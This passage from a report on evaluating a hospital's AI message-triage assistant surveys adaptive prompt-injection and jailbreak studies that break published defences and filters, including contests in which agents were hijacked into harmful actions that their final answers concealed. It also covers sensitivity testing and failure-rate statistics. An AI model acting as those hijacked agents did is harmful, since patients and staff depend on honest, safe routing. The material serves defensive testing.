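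Nasr and colleagues, who include researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, tested 12 published defences against both kinds of attack. Most of the original papers had reported attack success rates near zero, usually after trying a fixed set of known attacks. Nasr and colleagues instead used adaptive attacks, in which a person or a program tries an input, scores the system's response, keeps what worked best and revises it. The success rate rose above 90% for most of the defences. It rose from as little as 1% to above 95% for two defences that rely on extra instructions to the model, and from 2% to 96% for one that trains the model on examples of attacks. Of four separate filters that screen for attacks, three let through more than 90%, and the fourth let through 71%.

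People did even better than programs. On a selected set of scenarios, the automated search succeeded 69% of the time, while contestants succeeded at least once in every scenario. The comparison favours the contestants because it combines the efforts of more than 500 people, but people attacking a hospital can also combine their efforts.

These attackers had far more computing power and patience than most real ones. Nasr and colleagues deliberately ignored how much computing and effort each attack took, because they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken at all. Their results therefore give little idea of how well a defence protects against casual attackers, and they accept that filters can stop unsophisticated attacks. But one skilled attacker can publish a method that thousands of unskilled people then copy, so the hospital can't assume that unskilled attackers will use only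 simple attacks.

Adaptive attacks are sometimes less successful. Zorz reports that a newer defence, PIPETTE, kept the success rate of ready-made attacks below 0.5% on a public set of agent tasks. Attackers who revised their attempts about 250 times succeeded on up to 10% of 40 known weak spots. The two figures come from different tasks, so the gap between them doesn't reliably measure how much adapting helps. Still, 10% is much lower than the 90% that Nasr and colleagues found, even though these tasks were chosen for their weakness.

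### Differences between current systems

In Gray Swan's November 2026 contest, the success rate per attempt ranged from 0.3% for GPT-6.1 Terra to 11.4% for Nemotron 3.5 Super VL. If attempts were independent, an attacker would need about six tries for an even chance of success against the weaker model and 231 against the stronger. FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) found that in July, the safeguards of Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held against attempts to get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be broken for under $300. A hospital that builds its own assistant can therefore gain a lot of protection just by choosing a different model.

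*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a contest in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to hijack agents running on 13 models. An attempt succeeded only if the agent took a harmful action and its final answer showed no sign of it. The success rate ranged from 0.5% against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% against Gemini 2.5 Pro, and a model's capability was only weakly related to its robustness. Successes kept rising in step with attempts throughout the contest, so there was no sign that the attackers were running out of ideas.

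Overall, 3.2% of attempts succeeded. Contestants could see a response before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and 12.8% of submissions succeeded. A supplier could truthfully advertise either figure. Dziemian and colleagues also warn that a few skilled people strongly influenced the results, and that contestants knew more about each task than a real attacker normally would. They therefore treat the rates as an upper limit on how vulnerable the agents are to a single message, not as an estimate of how often attacks happen.

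Selected attacks can also succeed often even when the overall success rate per attempt is low. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes an earlier contest in which about 3.4% of 1.8 million attempts succeeded. When the organisers ran a selected set of the attacks, models produced 20% to 60% of the forbidden behaviours with one query per behaviour, depending on the model. With ten queries per behaviour, most models produced nearly all of them.

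### Common mistakes

The easiest mistake is to run only a fixed list of old attacks. Developers can train their models on any public list, and OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) says that OpenAI's latest models have already saturated the commonly used robustness tests, so the company trained a model to invent new attacks. CAISI, the US government's centre for testing AI, found that an older model, an upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet, resisted attacks from previous tests much better than its predecessor, but attack success rose dramatically once testers designed new attacks for it. Old attacks are still worth an hour of testing, because failing them is informative. FAR.AI's *Security Stress Test* (2026) found that a public attack on an earlier DeepSeek model worked unchanged on DeepSeek-V4-Pro.

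Testers also stop when the money runs out and write "none found", which may only mean that they attacked badly. *RAISED* (2026), a paper on a defence for agents, reports that an adaptive attack program never got enough feedback to improve its attempts, and rightly does not count the program's failure as evidence of robustness. The hospital can check its own testers by giving them a second copy of the assistant with a few planted weaknesses. If they miss most of these, their "none found" on the real assistant is very weak evidence that it is secure.

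Scoring harmless outputs as successful attacks makes a system look worse than it is. Chouldechova and colleagues looked at ten supposedly forbidden requests about politics in a published test and judged that only one clearly broke OpenAI's policy. Graders also make mistakes. Suppose 10 of 1,000 attacks on the hospital's assistant really succeed, and the grader flags all 10 but also flags 5% of the failed attacks. The count would then be about 60, six times the true number. Successful attacks also differ in how much harm they do. *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* (Ferreira, 2026) reports on an industry proposal to grade each jailbreak by what it lets the attacker do, how widely it works and how easy it is to use.

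The last mistake is to test the system only with its filter or only without it. The filter may stop attacks that work on the bare model, but some hospitals may turn it off, so the supplier should test both ways. If 40 of 500 attacks work without the filter and two work with it, the hospital knows that it relies on the filter to stop nearly all the attacks that work on the bare model, and that a new test is needed before anyone switches the filter off.

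The tests should also include ordinary messages, because an assistant that marked everything urgent would defeat the extortionist but cause the disruption the vandal wants. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) presents a safety index that scores models both on refusing harmful requests and on answering harmless ones.

### What a clean result supports

Suppose two nurses and two security specialists spend three weeks making 2,400 attempts to get urgent messages marked routine. They can see the assistant's instructions and filters, and they find most of the planted weaknesses, but no attempt on the real assistant works. The hospital can say that the assistant resisted about twelve person-weeks of skilled work by people with good access. This is useful evidence that it would resist an amateur extortionist who has less skill and access and gives up after a few days, but much weaker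 evidence that it would resist a criminal gang that expects a large ransom and can keep trying for months. It is no evidence about the impatient patient or the vandal, because they want routine messages marked urgent and the testers never tried that.

The hospital can't conclude that fewer than one attack in 2,400 will succeed, because the testers chose every attempt themselves, and a failure rate has to be estimated from cases drawn at random from the use it describes. The next attacker will also choose what to try, and may know a trick that nobody thought of during those three weeks. *Bounding the Black Box* (2026) proposes statistical certificates for AI systems that likewise apply only to a stated range of inputs. Nasr and colleagues write that the most a test can do is "fail to prove that the defense is broken".

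## Measuring how outputs change when inputs change

Testers can rewrite a message until the assistant fails, as an attacker would, but they can also change many messages according to a plan and count how often the output changes. For example, they might add spelling mistakes to 500 messages and find that 40 move to a different queue. This gives the hospital an estimate of how often spelling mistakes affect routing, which a successful attack doesn't measure. The estimate is useful because patients misspell words far more often than they attack the assistant.

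### Paired tests

In a paired test, the tester runs the system on two versions of an input and compares the outputs. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing and use it when the right output is hard to determine. A programmer who doesn't know the sine of 1.2 can still check that a program gives the same answer for sin(1.2) and sin(π − 1.2), which are always equal. If the answers differ, the program has a fault.

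The hospital can't ask nurses to label 200,000 messages a year. But a nurse can say that two spelling mistakes shouldn't move a message to another queue, without deciding which queue is right. An invariance test adds the mistakes and checks that the queue stays the same. In a directional test, the tester changes something that should matter and checks that the output changes in the expected direction. CheckList, the grid of tests described earlier, includes both kinds.

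| Change to the message | What should happen |
|---|---|
| Add two spelling mistakes | Same queue |
| Swap the order of two symptoms | Same queue |
| Add "sorry to bother you" | Same queue |
| Change "he" to "she" in a message about a sprained wrist | Same queue |
| Add "and now I'm short of breath" to a message about a sore calf | More urgent |
| Change a chemotherapy patient's temperature from 36.8°C to 38.5°C | More urgent |
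| Change "the rash is spreading" to "the rash has gone" | No more urgent than before |

An assistant that marks every message same-day would pass every invariance test, so the hospital needs directional tests too. Tests of changes that should raise the urgency have to start with messages outside the urgent queue, because urgent messages are already at the highest level.

Most of the effort goes into deciding whether a change to the input should change the output. Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, had a language model rewrite 60 medical cases in patients' language without adding or removing any facts. A physician then judged that eight of the rewrites had altered the urgency or the content, and the researchers replaced them. Without that check, a model that changed its answer on any of those eight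 cases might have been right to do so.

Automatic synonym-finders make similar mistakes. *When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) describes a program that replaces each medical term with the most similar candidate. In one example, it replaces "auscultation", the act of listening to the chest, with "stethoscope", the instrument used to do it.

A patient's sex is harder still, because it matters for some complaints and not for others. Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues (2026) used a keyword list in *Sense and Sensitivity* to remove cases that mentioned pregnancy, sex-specific organs and the like before swapping patients' sex. This is a sensible precaution, but it can't catch every case where sex matters. A message about sudden lower abdominal pain may contain none of the keywords, yet in a young woman the pain could mean an ectopic pregnancy.

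Changes of tone can also alter the medical content. *The MedPerturb Dataset* (2025) used a model to add uncertain language that would "make the patient sound more unsure". "I have chest pain" might become "I think it might be chest pain", and a nurse could reasonably treat the two differently. The nurses who check the variants should therefore remove any pair whose two versions they would answer differently.

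### Sensitivity analysis

The hospital can learn from a count of changed answers that spelling matters, but not whether it matters more than tone or only in long messages. Scientists have asked the same kind of question about computer models for decades, and they call the methods for answering it sensitivity analysis. *From Heat Stress to Perception* (2026), for instance, uses one of these methods on models that predict how hot or cold people feel.

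The simplest method is to pick a starting point and change one factor at a time, recording the effect and resetting that factor before changing the next. Ten factors take only eleven runs, and if the output changes, the tester knows which factor caused it. But every result depends on the starting point.

Suppose the assistant gives each message an urgency score

Y = 3A + B + 2AB

where A is +1 if the message mentions chest pain and −1 if it doesn't, and B is +1 if a relative wrote the message and −1 if the patient did. The four combinations are equally common, and they score as follows:

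| | Patient writes (B = −1) | Relative writes (B = +1) |
|---|---|---|
| No chest pain (A = −1) | −2 | −4 |
| Chest pain (A = +1) | 0 | 6 |

When a relative writes instead of the patient, the score falls by 2 if the message doesn't mention chest pain and rises by 6 if it does. A tester who measures only one of these changes correctly and assumes it applies to every message would be wrong about half of them.

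The mathematician Ilya Sobol devised a method that varies all the factors together and then divides the variance of the output among them. In the example, the mean score is 0, so the variance is (4 + 16 + 0 + 36) ÷ 4 = 14. The first-order index of a factor is the share of this variance that the factor causes by itself:

Sᵢ = V(E[Y | Xᵢ]) ÷ V(Y)

Here V means variance, E means average, and Xᵢ is the factor. The tester holds the factor at each of its values in turn, averages the output over everything else, and takes the variance of those averages. The average score is 3 with chest pain and −3 without it. The variance of those two numbers is 9, and the total variance is 14, so chest pain has a first-order share of 9/14, or 64%. The averages for the writer are 1 and −1, so the writer's share is 1/14, or 7%. The remaining 4/14, or 29%, comes from the interaction between the two factors, the term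 2AB.

The total index also counts every interaction in which a factor takes part:

Tᵢ = 1 − V(E[Y | X₋ᵢ]) ÷ V(Y)

where X₋ᵢ means all the factors except factor i. The total share is 93% for chest pain (64% + 29%) and 36% for the writer (7% + 29%). These add up to more than 100% because both include the interaction. A tester who saw only the writer's first-order share of 7% might stop testing messages from relatives, so a factor is safe to ignore only when its total index is close to zero.

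Even a correct index measures variance rather than harm. Suppose the assistant marks a message urgent when its score is above 3. It then marks a report of chest pain urgent when a relative writes it (a score of 6) but not when the patient does (a score of 0). Who wrote the message has a first-order share of only 7%, yet that input alone determines whether a message about chest pain reaches the urgent queue.

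The shares also depend on how common each input is. If only one message in 100 mentioned chest pain, the first-order share of chest pain would fall from 64% to 25% and the writer's would rise from 7% to 64%, even though the assistant would score each message as before. Testers therefore need to either use the operational profile or state the mix they assumed.

Sobol indices take many runs. A common way to estimate them needs N × (k + 2) runs for k factors, where N is the number of random settings, so ten factors and 1,000 settings take 12,000 runs. In 1991 the statistician Max Morris published a cheaper method for finding out which factors deserve that much work. The tester chooses a random starting point and changes the factors one after another without changing them back. Each change gives an elementary effect:

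effect of factor i = (Y after the change − Y before it) ÷ size of the change

The tester then repeats this from, say, ten random starting points, which takes 10 × 11 = 110 runs for ten factors. The average size of a factor's effects, ignoring sign, shows how much the factor matters. The standard deviation of the effects shows how much the effect varies with the starting point. In this example, it varies because it depends on the other factor.

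In the example, each change goes from −1 to +1, so its size is 2. The writer's two effects are 6 ÷ 2 = 3 and −2 ÷ 2 = −1. Their opposite signs partly cancel, so their plain average is only 1, which makes the writer look unimportant. Their average size is 2, and their standard deviation is also 2, so the tester can see that the effect isn't constant. For chest pain, the effects are 5 and 1, with an average size of 3. Morris's method can only rank the factors roughly, but that is enough to discard those with no effect before doing the additional test runs needed to compute Sobol indices for the rest.

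### Applying the methods to a language model

The hospital's assistant outputs a queue rather than a score, so testers can count "urgent" as 1 and everything else as 0, and calculate the same indices on those numbers. They also have to replace numerical factors with lists of options, and run every combination on many messages, because an effect found on one message may not appear on another.

| Factor | Possible options | Who controls it |
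|---|---|---|
| Wording, tone and spelling | Plain, apologetic, misspelt | Patient |
| Language | English, Polish | Patient |
| Instructions to the model | Three ways of defining "urgent" | Supplier |
| Order of the examples in the instructions | Urgent examples first or last | Supplier |
| Answer format | One word, or a reason followed by a word | Supplier |
| Sampling seed | Different starting numbers for the model's random choices | Nobody, unless the supplier fixes it |

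If the assistant works badly with one order of examples, the supplier can choose another, lock it, and test again if anyone changes it. Sensitivity to the order of examples is therefore mostly a reason to choose the order carefully. Sensitivity to spelling will keep causing errors in use, because nobody can control how patients spell.

Testers also need to separate sensitivity from chance. Suppose the assistant marks a message urgent in half of its runs. Two runs on the same text will then disagree half the time, so a tester who changes the spelling between runs could easily blame the spelling for a difference that arose by chance. To avoid this mistake, testers can run each version several times.

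*Accuracy of a Commercial Large Language Model (ChatGPT) to Perform Disaster Triage* describes a trial built this way. Doctors wrote nine prompts, and the researchers ran each prompt ten times on each of 391 simulated patients, for 35,190 runs in all. They borrowed their terms from engineers' checks of measuring instruments. Repeatability refers to variation between runs of the same prompt, and reproducibility refers to variation between different prompts for the same patient.

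A steady overall score can hide changes between runs. In *Large language model triaging of simulated nephrology patient inbox messages*, ChatGPT twice sorted the same 150 invented messages to a kidney clinic by urgency. It got 140 right both times, but correctly sorted emergencies rose from 46 to 49 out of 50, while correctly sorted non-urgent messages fell from 49 to 46.

The hospital can measure how many messages change queue by chance by running unaltered messages twice. Suppose its testers do this with 500 messages and 15 change queue. If 40 change queue after the testers add spelling mistakes, that is about 25 more than chance would explain. The direction of the changes also matters. If 30 of the 40 moved to a less urgent queue and 10 to a more urgent one, spelling mistakes are mostly putting patients at risk and not just wasting staff time.

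Testers usually report sensitivity in three ways. The flip rate is the share of pairs in which the answer changes. The spread is the gap between the best and worst overall scores. The worst case is the share of inputs that the system gets right under every variant. These can give very different impressions of the same system. Suppose two assistants each sort 100 urgent messages under three wordings of the instructions, and each misses five messages every time:

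| | Always misses the same five | Misses a different five each time |
|---|---|---|
| Caught under each wording | 95 | 95 |
| Spread | 0 points | 0 points |
| Flip rate between any two wordings | 0% | 10% |
| Caught under all three wordings | 95 | 85 |

The right-hand column is probably closer to how language models behave. Sadrieh (2026), in *Prompt-agnostic Language Models*, tested four models and found that, on average, 54% of the variability in individual results came from the interaction between the wording of the prompt and the example. A wording was rarely the best or worst for every example. Anyone who compares only overall scores will miss most of this effect.

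As testers try more variants, the spread tends to widen and the worst case tends to get worse, so testers should report how many they tried. Searching for the worst variant is an adversarial test, and its result is weak evidence of how the system performs for a typical patient.

### How much the prompt matters

Early studies found that small changes to a prompt could have large effects. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, report that researchers in 2021 saw shifts of up to 30% from small changes in prompt structure, and that a 2024 study found differences of up to 76 points between formats. *POSIX* (2024) proposed an index of sensitivity across prompts that share the same intent but differ in wording, layout or spelling. Most of the models in these studies are now obsolete, but Su and colleagues found large effects in somewhat newer ones.

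In one study, researchers changed only the character that separates the worked examples in a prompt, trying 30 characters such as commas and hash signs. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, the gap between the best and worst character was 18 points for a Llama model, 24 for a Qwen model and 29 for a Gemma model. The researchers could rank any of the three first by choosing the character. A Llama model almost nine times the size of the first was no less sensitive to the choice. GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?".

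That last gap of 46 points is real but easy to misread, because GPT-4o averaged 69% over all the characters and the question mark alone accounts for more than half of the variance. A supplier who picked a character at random would usually do much better than 33%. Su and colleagues also found that telling the model which separator to expect made it steadier, and raised one model's score by 14 points. The hospital therefore has reason to record the exact prompt and test again after any change to it, however trivial it looks.

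Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, offer a partial explanation from small open models. They treat a model as a mathematical function and derive an approximate limit on how far an answer's probability can move between two prompts with the same meaning:

change in log probability ≤ size of the gradient × distance between the prompts inside the model

The gradient measures how strongly the answer responds to small internal changes. Liu and Chu found that prompts with the same meaning moved further apart as a model processed them. In one Llama model, the distance grew from nearly 0 to about 70 across the layers. They had expected the prompts to move closer together, as pictures of the same kind of object do in an image classifier. A high limit on how much the answer can change doesn't prove that it changes much. Their stronger evidence is that forcing the distance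 to zero at one layer made the model less sensitive.

*Flaw or Artifact?* (Hua, Tang et al., 2025) argues that rigid scoring causes much of the sensitivity found in earlier studies. A scoring program may accept only one exact form of an answer and mark other correct forms wrong. If a changed prompt leads the model to write "the second option" instead of "B", its score falls even though its answer is the same.

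The researchers tested seven models with 12 prompt templates and scored the answers both by the usual rigid methods and with another language model that judged whether the meaning was right. On a set of science questions, Gemma 2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90% across the templates under rigid scoring, with a standard deviation of 28 points. The standard deviation fell to 0.5 points with the judge. The paper also reports a range of 17 points with the judge, but that is impossible with such a small standard deviation and is probably a typo for 1.7. The ranking of the models was also much more consistent across templates with the judge.

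This is a serious challenge to the early studies, and other results support it. *Are We Evaluating Knowledge or Phrasing?* (2026) reports that crediting a model for its best paraphrase of each answer, instead of one fixed wording, narrowed score gaps by 1.5 to 2.5 points on similar science questions. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences* (2026), researchers asked four models which of two things they would attend to first, such as a painting or a dog left out in the rain. The researchers reworded 262 such questions, ran each version four times and found no reliable shift. They first discarded any rewording that either of two judges rejected, and they warn that other rewordings might still have an effect.

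But the human check in *Flaw or Artifact?* also suggests that some sensitivity to prompts is real. People marked the answers to 300 questions, each asked with all 12 templates. For 27% of the questions, and almost half of the hardest science questions, some templates led to right answers and others to wrong ones. Rigid scoring can't explain those changes, because people did the marking. Average scores are therefore much steadier than the early studies suggested, but individual answers still change fairly often, which matters when someone, such as a patient with a stroke, depends on a single answer.

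The same criticism about scoring might apply to the separator study, since an odd character could also change the form of the answer. However, Su and colleagues found that good separators directed more of a model's internal attention to the relevant parts of the examples, which suggests that at least some of the effect was real. A buyer can settle such a question most easily by reading 50 of the answers that changed from right to wrong.

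### Scoring and answer format in triage

The same dispute affects the finding, reported earlier, that ChatGPT Health underrated 52% of emergencies in a test with a fixed answer format. Fraile Navarro and colleagues ran the reference versions of that study's 60 cases through six other models. They varied both the wording of the case and the form of the answer, and measured how often the answer was acceptable:

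| | Answer as one of four letters | Answer in free text |
|---|---|---|
| Original wording | 81.8% | 80.6% |
| Patient-style wording | 84.4% | 78.7% |

Patient-style wording raised the score by 2.6 points when models chose a lettered option and lowered it by 1.9 points when they answered in their own words. The worked example has the same kind of reversal, though both differences here are small and the 1.9-point drop could be due to chance. A tester who tried only one answer format would have drawn the wrong conclusion about the other.

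The differences were much larger on the four clear emergencies. With the original wording, the models underrated 17% of them when they answered with a letter and 35% when they answered in free text. With patient-style wording, the figures were 21% and 50%. The free-text answers on the two hardest cases typically told the patient to be seen that day, and to go to the emergency department if certain signs appeared. Two judging models, which had to fit this advice onto a four-point scale, scored it as "see a doctor within 24–48 hours". Fraile Navarro and colleagues accept that their design can't fully separate changes in the advice from changes in how the judges scored it.

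The effect of the format can even reverse between two sizes of the same model. In *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?*, Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues (2026) report that free text raised a small Gemma model's accuracy by 17 points and lowered a larger one's by 10. Whichever format they used, they could tell from the models' internal activity on the case description whether the case was an emergency. The format therefore seems to affect how a model selects its answer more than how it processes the case. The hospital should test its assistant in the format it will use, and shouldn't assume that results from a chatbot apply to it.

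### Altering what patients write

The 12 templates in *Flaw or Artifact?* left the question itself unchanged, so they reveal little about sensitivity to patients' wording. Gourabathina and colleagues tested this by altering patients' sex or tone in medical cases and comparing the judgements of five language models with those of ten physicians. For each case, the models and physicians decided whether the patient could manage at home, needed to see someone in person, or needed a test or referral. No physician saw two versions of the same case.

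On unaltered cases, GPT-4o was right 91.7% of the time and the physicians 90.5%. When the researchers made the patients' language more colourful, GPT-4o's accuracy fell by 10 percentage points. Changing the tone generally harmed the performance of GPT-4o, Llama and Qwen more than changing the patient's sex did. Most of the models also recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and altering the cases often increased the rate further. In the hospital, that would fill the urgent queue with non-urgent messages.

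A colourful rewrite may have changed the medical facts, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis using only cases where the physicians' majority answer stayed the same. The models still lost accuracy, by an average of 1.3 points for MedGemma, 3.5 for Llama, 3.6 for GPT-4o, 13.0 for Qwen and 14.2 for DeepSeek. The physicians' own accuracy changed by less than one point, but the researchers had selected the cases for stable physician answers, so the models' losses are more informative than the comparison with physicians. All five models are now old, so the figures don't predict how the hospital's assistant will perform, but they are a reason to run this test on it.

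The supplement to *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations* reports that in borderline cases, the advice shifted in 13.3% of answers when family or friends had played down the symptoms, compared with 3.3% when they had not. In clear-cut cases, the researchers found no reliable effect. They also found no reliable effect of the patient's race or sex, but the test was too small to rule one out. Advice shifted in 9.2% of borderline answers for women and 7.5% for men, and the confidence interval includes odds of a shift three times as high for women. A finding of no difference is weak unless the tester also reports how large a difference the test could have missed.

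Alkaeed's study found milder effects than its abstract suggests. The abstract says models "often break down" when sentences change structure. In the main results, which cover 100 medical exam questions, 98% to 99% of responses to the original questions were valid. That share fell by 2 to 3 percentage points when words changed and by 5 to 6 when sentences changed. Models trained on medical text did no better than general ones. Most of the models are several years old, and a five-point drop on 100 questions means about five answers.

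Spelling mistakes can reduce accuracy more on other tasks. In *Lexical Perturbations Disrupt LLM Reasoning* (2026), GPT-4o solved 90% of 100 school mathematics problems when told to work step by step, but only 70% after the researchers added typing errors. Sorting messages may be easier than arithmetic, where one wrong digit can spoil a calculation, but a wrong digit in a temperature could also hide an emergency.

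### Stable answers can still be wrong

A system can be steady and still inaccurate. In Gourabathina and colleagues' study, MedGemma had the lowest accuracy on unaltered cases but was one of the steadiest models when the cases changed.

ChatGPT Health gave a similar result on one of the cases in its triage study, a patient whose asthma attack hadn't fully responded to an inhaler. In the version without measurements, the researchers varied the patient's race, sex and circumstances in 16 ways, and the tool gave an answer below the emergency level in 15 of them. An invariance test would have found almost nothing wrong. A physician who later reviewed the case for Fraile Navarro and colleagues didn't agree that the emergency department was the only acceptable answer, so the tool may have been consistently right. Deciding whether it was requires a judgement about the right answer, which an invariance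 test doesn't provide.

Models can also change their answers too little. If a patient writes about a sore calf on Monday and breathlessness on Tuesday, the second message should change the answer. *CARE-Bench*, the set of medical cases described earlier, reveals a patient's story in stages because a single complete message wouldn't test whether a system updates its advice as the patient says more. *LLMs Anchor on Chief Complaint and Fail to Integrate Evidence* (2026) reports that language models stick too closely to the complaint that brought the patient in.

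Some studies compare outputs with a similarity score, which can hide this failure because it is high when two texts use related words. Alkaeed warns that such scores can miss a negation or a change in the stage of a disease. "Go to hospital" and "don't go to hospital" share almost all their words. The hospital should count changes of queue instead of using similarity scores.

If the hospital asks only for a low flip rate, suppliers also have a reason to make an assistant that responds too little to changes in its input. Suppose a new version cuts the number of messages that change queue after spelling mistakes from 40 in 500 to 10, but passes only 81% of directional tests, down from 96%. It copes better with bad spelling but is more likely to leave the breathless patient's message in the routine queue.

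## Estimating a failure rate from test results

The hospital's doctors will accept an assistant that marks at most one in 200 urgent messages as routine, and they want 95% confidence that it stays within that limit. Flip rates and attack results can't provide this confidence, because the testers chose the changes and the attacks. The hospital needs a random sample of actual urgent messages from patients, and a way to calculate an upper bound on the miss rate from the number of misses in that sample.

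### When every case passes

Suppose the assistant sorts n randomly drawn urgent messages and misses none. Its true miss rate, p, could still be well above zero, because even a poor assistant sometimes has a lucky run. If the messages are independent, the chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)^n. The 95% confidence bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)^n is close to e^(−pn), and e^(−3) is about 0.05. So pn is about 3, and

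upper bound ≈ 3 ÷ n

A clean run of 100 messages therefore supports a limit of 3%, and a clean run of 600 supports the hospital's limit of 0.5%.

A 95% confidence level means that if the failure rate were above the bound, a test this long would finish without a failure at most 5% of the time, as *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains. People often mistake this for a 95% chance that the rate is below the bound. If the hospital tried 100 assistants that were all slightly worse than the limit, about five would pass, and the hospital would be wrong about all five.

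A test that allows no misses is also hard on good assistants. One that misses only one urgent message in 1,000, five times better than the limit, still has a 45% chance of missing at least one in 600. The hospital can allow a few misses if it tests more messages:

| Misses allowed | Urgent messages needed | Chance of passing for an assistant that misses 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | about 600 | 55% |
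| 1 | about 950 | 75% |
| 2 | about 1,260 | 87% |
| 5 | about 2,100 | 98% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it sees any results. Suppose it plans for 600 messages, finds one miss, and then continues to 950, hoping to find no more. An assistant whose failure rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.5%.

Most of the work is finding the urgent messages. About 1% of messages are urgent, so nurses have to screen about 60,000 to find 600, which takes 500 hours at half a minute each. The plan that allows five misses needs more urgent messages than the hospital receives in a year. The clinic where the hospital wants to start receives about 100 urgent messages a year and would take six years to supply 600, so the hospital has to use its past records instead.

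Taking only the messages that staff treated as urgent at the time would avoid nearly all of the screening, but it would leave out the emergencies that staff overlooked, which the assistant may well overlook too. As a compromise, nurses could read every message that staff or a keyword search had flagged, plus a random tenth of the rest, and count each urgent message from that tenth as ten. The estimate would be fair but less precise, because a single miss in that tenth would also count as ten.

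### Why edge cases don't count towards the 600

The hospital's 300 edge cases can't make up half of the sample, because the testers picked them for their difficulty and the formula needs random draws. Difficult messages can still contribute if the hospital weights them by how common they are. Suppose they make up 1% of urgent messages, and the assistant misses 20% of them and 0.1% of the others:

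miss rate = 0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.1% ≈ 0.3%

That is within the limit, though two-thirds of the misses come from the 1% of messages that are difficult. If difficult messages instead make up 3% of urgent ones, the overall miss rate is about 0.7%, which is over the limit. The 20% also has to be measured on difficult messages that patients really sent. Cases that doctors wrote to be as tricky as possible would probably overstate it.

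Even with reweighting, the hospital still needs a large random sample. To show that the assistant misses at most 0.1% of ordinary messages, the hospital has to test about 3,000 of them without finding a miss. If it tests only 600 and all of them pass, the upper bound on the miss rate for ordinary messages is 0.5%, which is nearly the whole limit before the hospital adds the difficult messages.

### Related cases and repeated runs

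A sample of 600 can contain much less evidence than its size suggests. Suppose the testers have only 60 real urgent messages and a model writes ten versions of each. An assistant that recognises a stroke in one version will usually recognise it in the other nine. Survey statisticians allow for this with the formula

effective number of cases = number of cases ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

where m is the number of cases in each group and ρ is the correlation between results in the same group, from 0 for unrelated results to 1 for identical ones. With m = 10 and ρ = 0.5, the 600 cases are worth about 109, and the upper bound after a clean test rises from 0.5% to almost 3%.

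Testers can use a bootstrap to estimate how much a failure rate varies. They draw whole groups at random, allowing repeats, recalculate the failure rate, and repeat this thousands of times. Ghafouri (2026), in *Can LLM Judges Catch Unsafe Clinical Actions?*, redrew 162 tasks 10,000 times, keeping the runs of each task together. *ScopeBench* (2026), a test of whether AI agents stay within the limits of their assignment, also uses a bootstrap by task. The method doesn't work if nothing has failed, because every redraw then has a failure rate of zero.

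Failures can also cluster in time. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) gives the examples of software that stays in a corrupted state after one error and a self-driving car that makes several mistakes in a row when conditions suddenly change. At the hospital, a filter might stop working for a weekend. A sample from a single month could miss such a period, so the hospital should spread its sample over the year.

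Running the same 600 messages five times gives 3,000 results but adds no new messages, though it does help find messages that the assistant gets wrong only occasionally. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) tested five open models on 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave harmful answers to 1.6% of them when it answered once and always chose the most likely next word. When it answered each request 10,000 times and picked words at random according to their probabilities, it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them. For Olmo-3-7B, the figures were 0.3% and 17.9%.

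Another model decided which answers were harmful, and even a very good grader makes mistakes over 10,000 answers. Even if no answer were harmful, a grader that wrongly flagged one in 10,000 would produce a figure of about 63%. Olmo's much lower result suggests that this grader made such mistakes less often, but some of the rare failures may still be grading errors.

### Correcting for the grader's mistakes

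Suppose the supplier collects 10,000 messages that look urgent, and a language model decides which of them the assistant wrongly marked routine. The assistant has really failed on 50, or 0.5%. The grader catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 1% of good outputs, so it reports

0.5% × 90% + 99.5% × 1% ≈ 1.45%

This is nearly three times the true rate, and most of it comes from good outputs. If the supplier knows the grader's two error rates, it can work backwards:

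true rate = (reported rate − false-alarm rate) ÷ (catch rate − false-alarm rate)

In this example, the corrected failure rate is (1.445% − 1%) ÷ (90% − 1%) = 0.5%. Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) applies it to model graders. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) adjusts the limit instead of the result. A limit of 0.5% on real failures becomes a limit of 1% + 89% × 0.5% = 1.445% on reported failures, and the supplier has to show convincingly that the reported rate is below it.

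The false-alarm rate is hard to measure precisely enough. If nurses check the grader on 1,000 good outputs and find that it flagged ten, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 1.8%. The corrected failure rate is about 1.1%, twice the limit, if the false-alarm rate is 0.5%, but falls below zero, which is impossible, if it is 1.8%. When real failures are rarer than false alarms, a small error in the false-alarm rate can shift the corrected failure rate by more than the true failure rate itself.

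The supplier can avoid most of this by paying nurses to read the roughly 145 flagged messages. They throw out about 100 false alarms and keep 45 real failures. Dividing 45 by the catch rate of 90% gives an estimate of 50 failures. The supplier still has to estimate the catch rate by trying the grader on known failures, but errors in that rate matter less. If the grader caught only 80%, the estimate would be 56 failures instead of 50.

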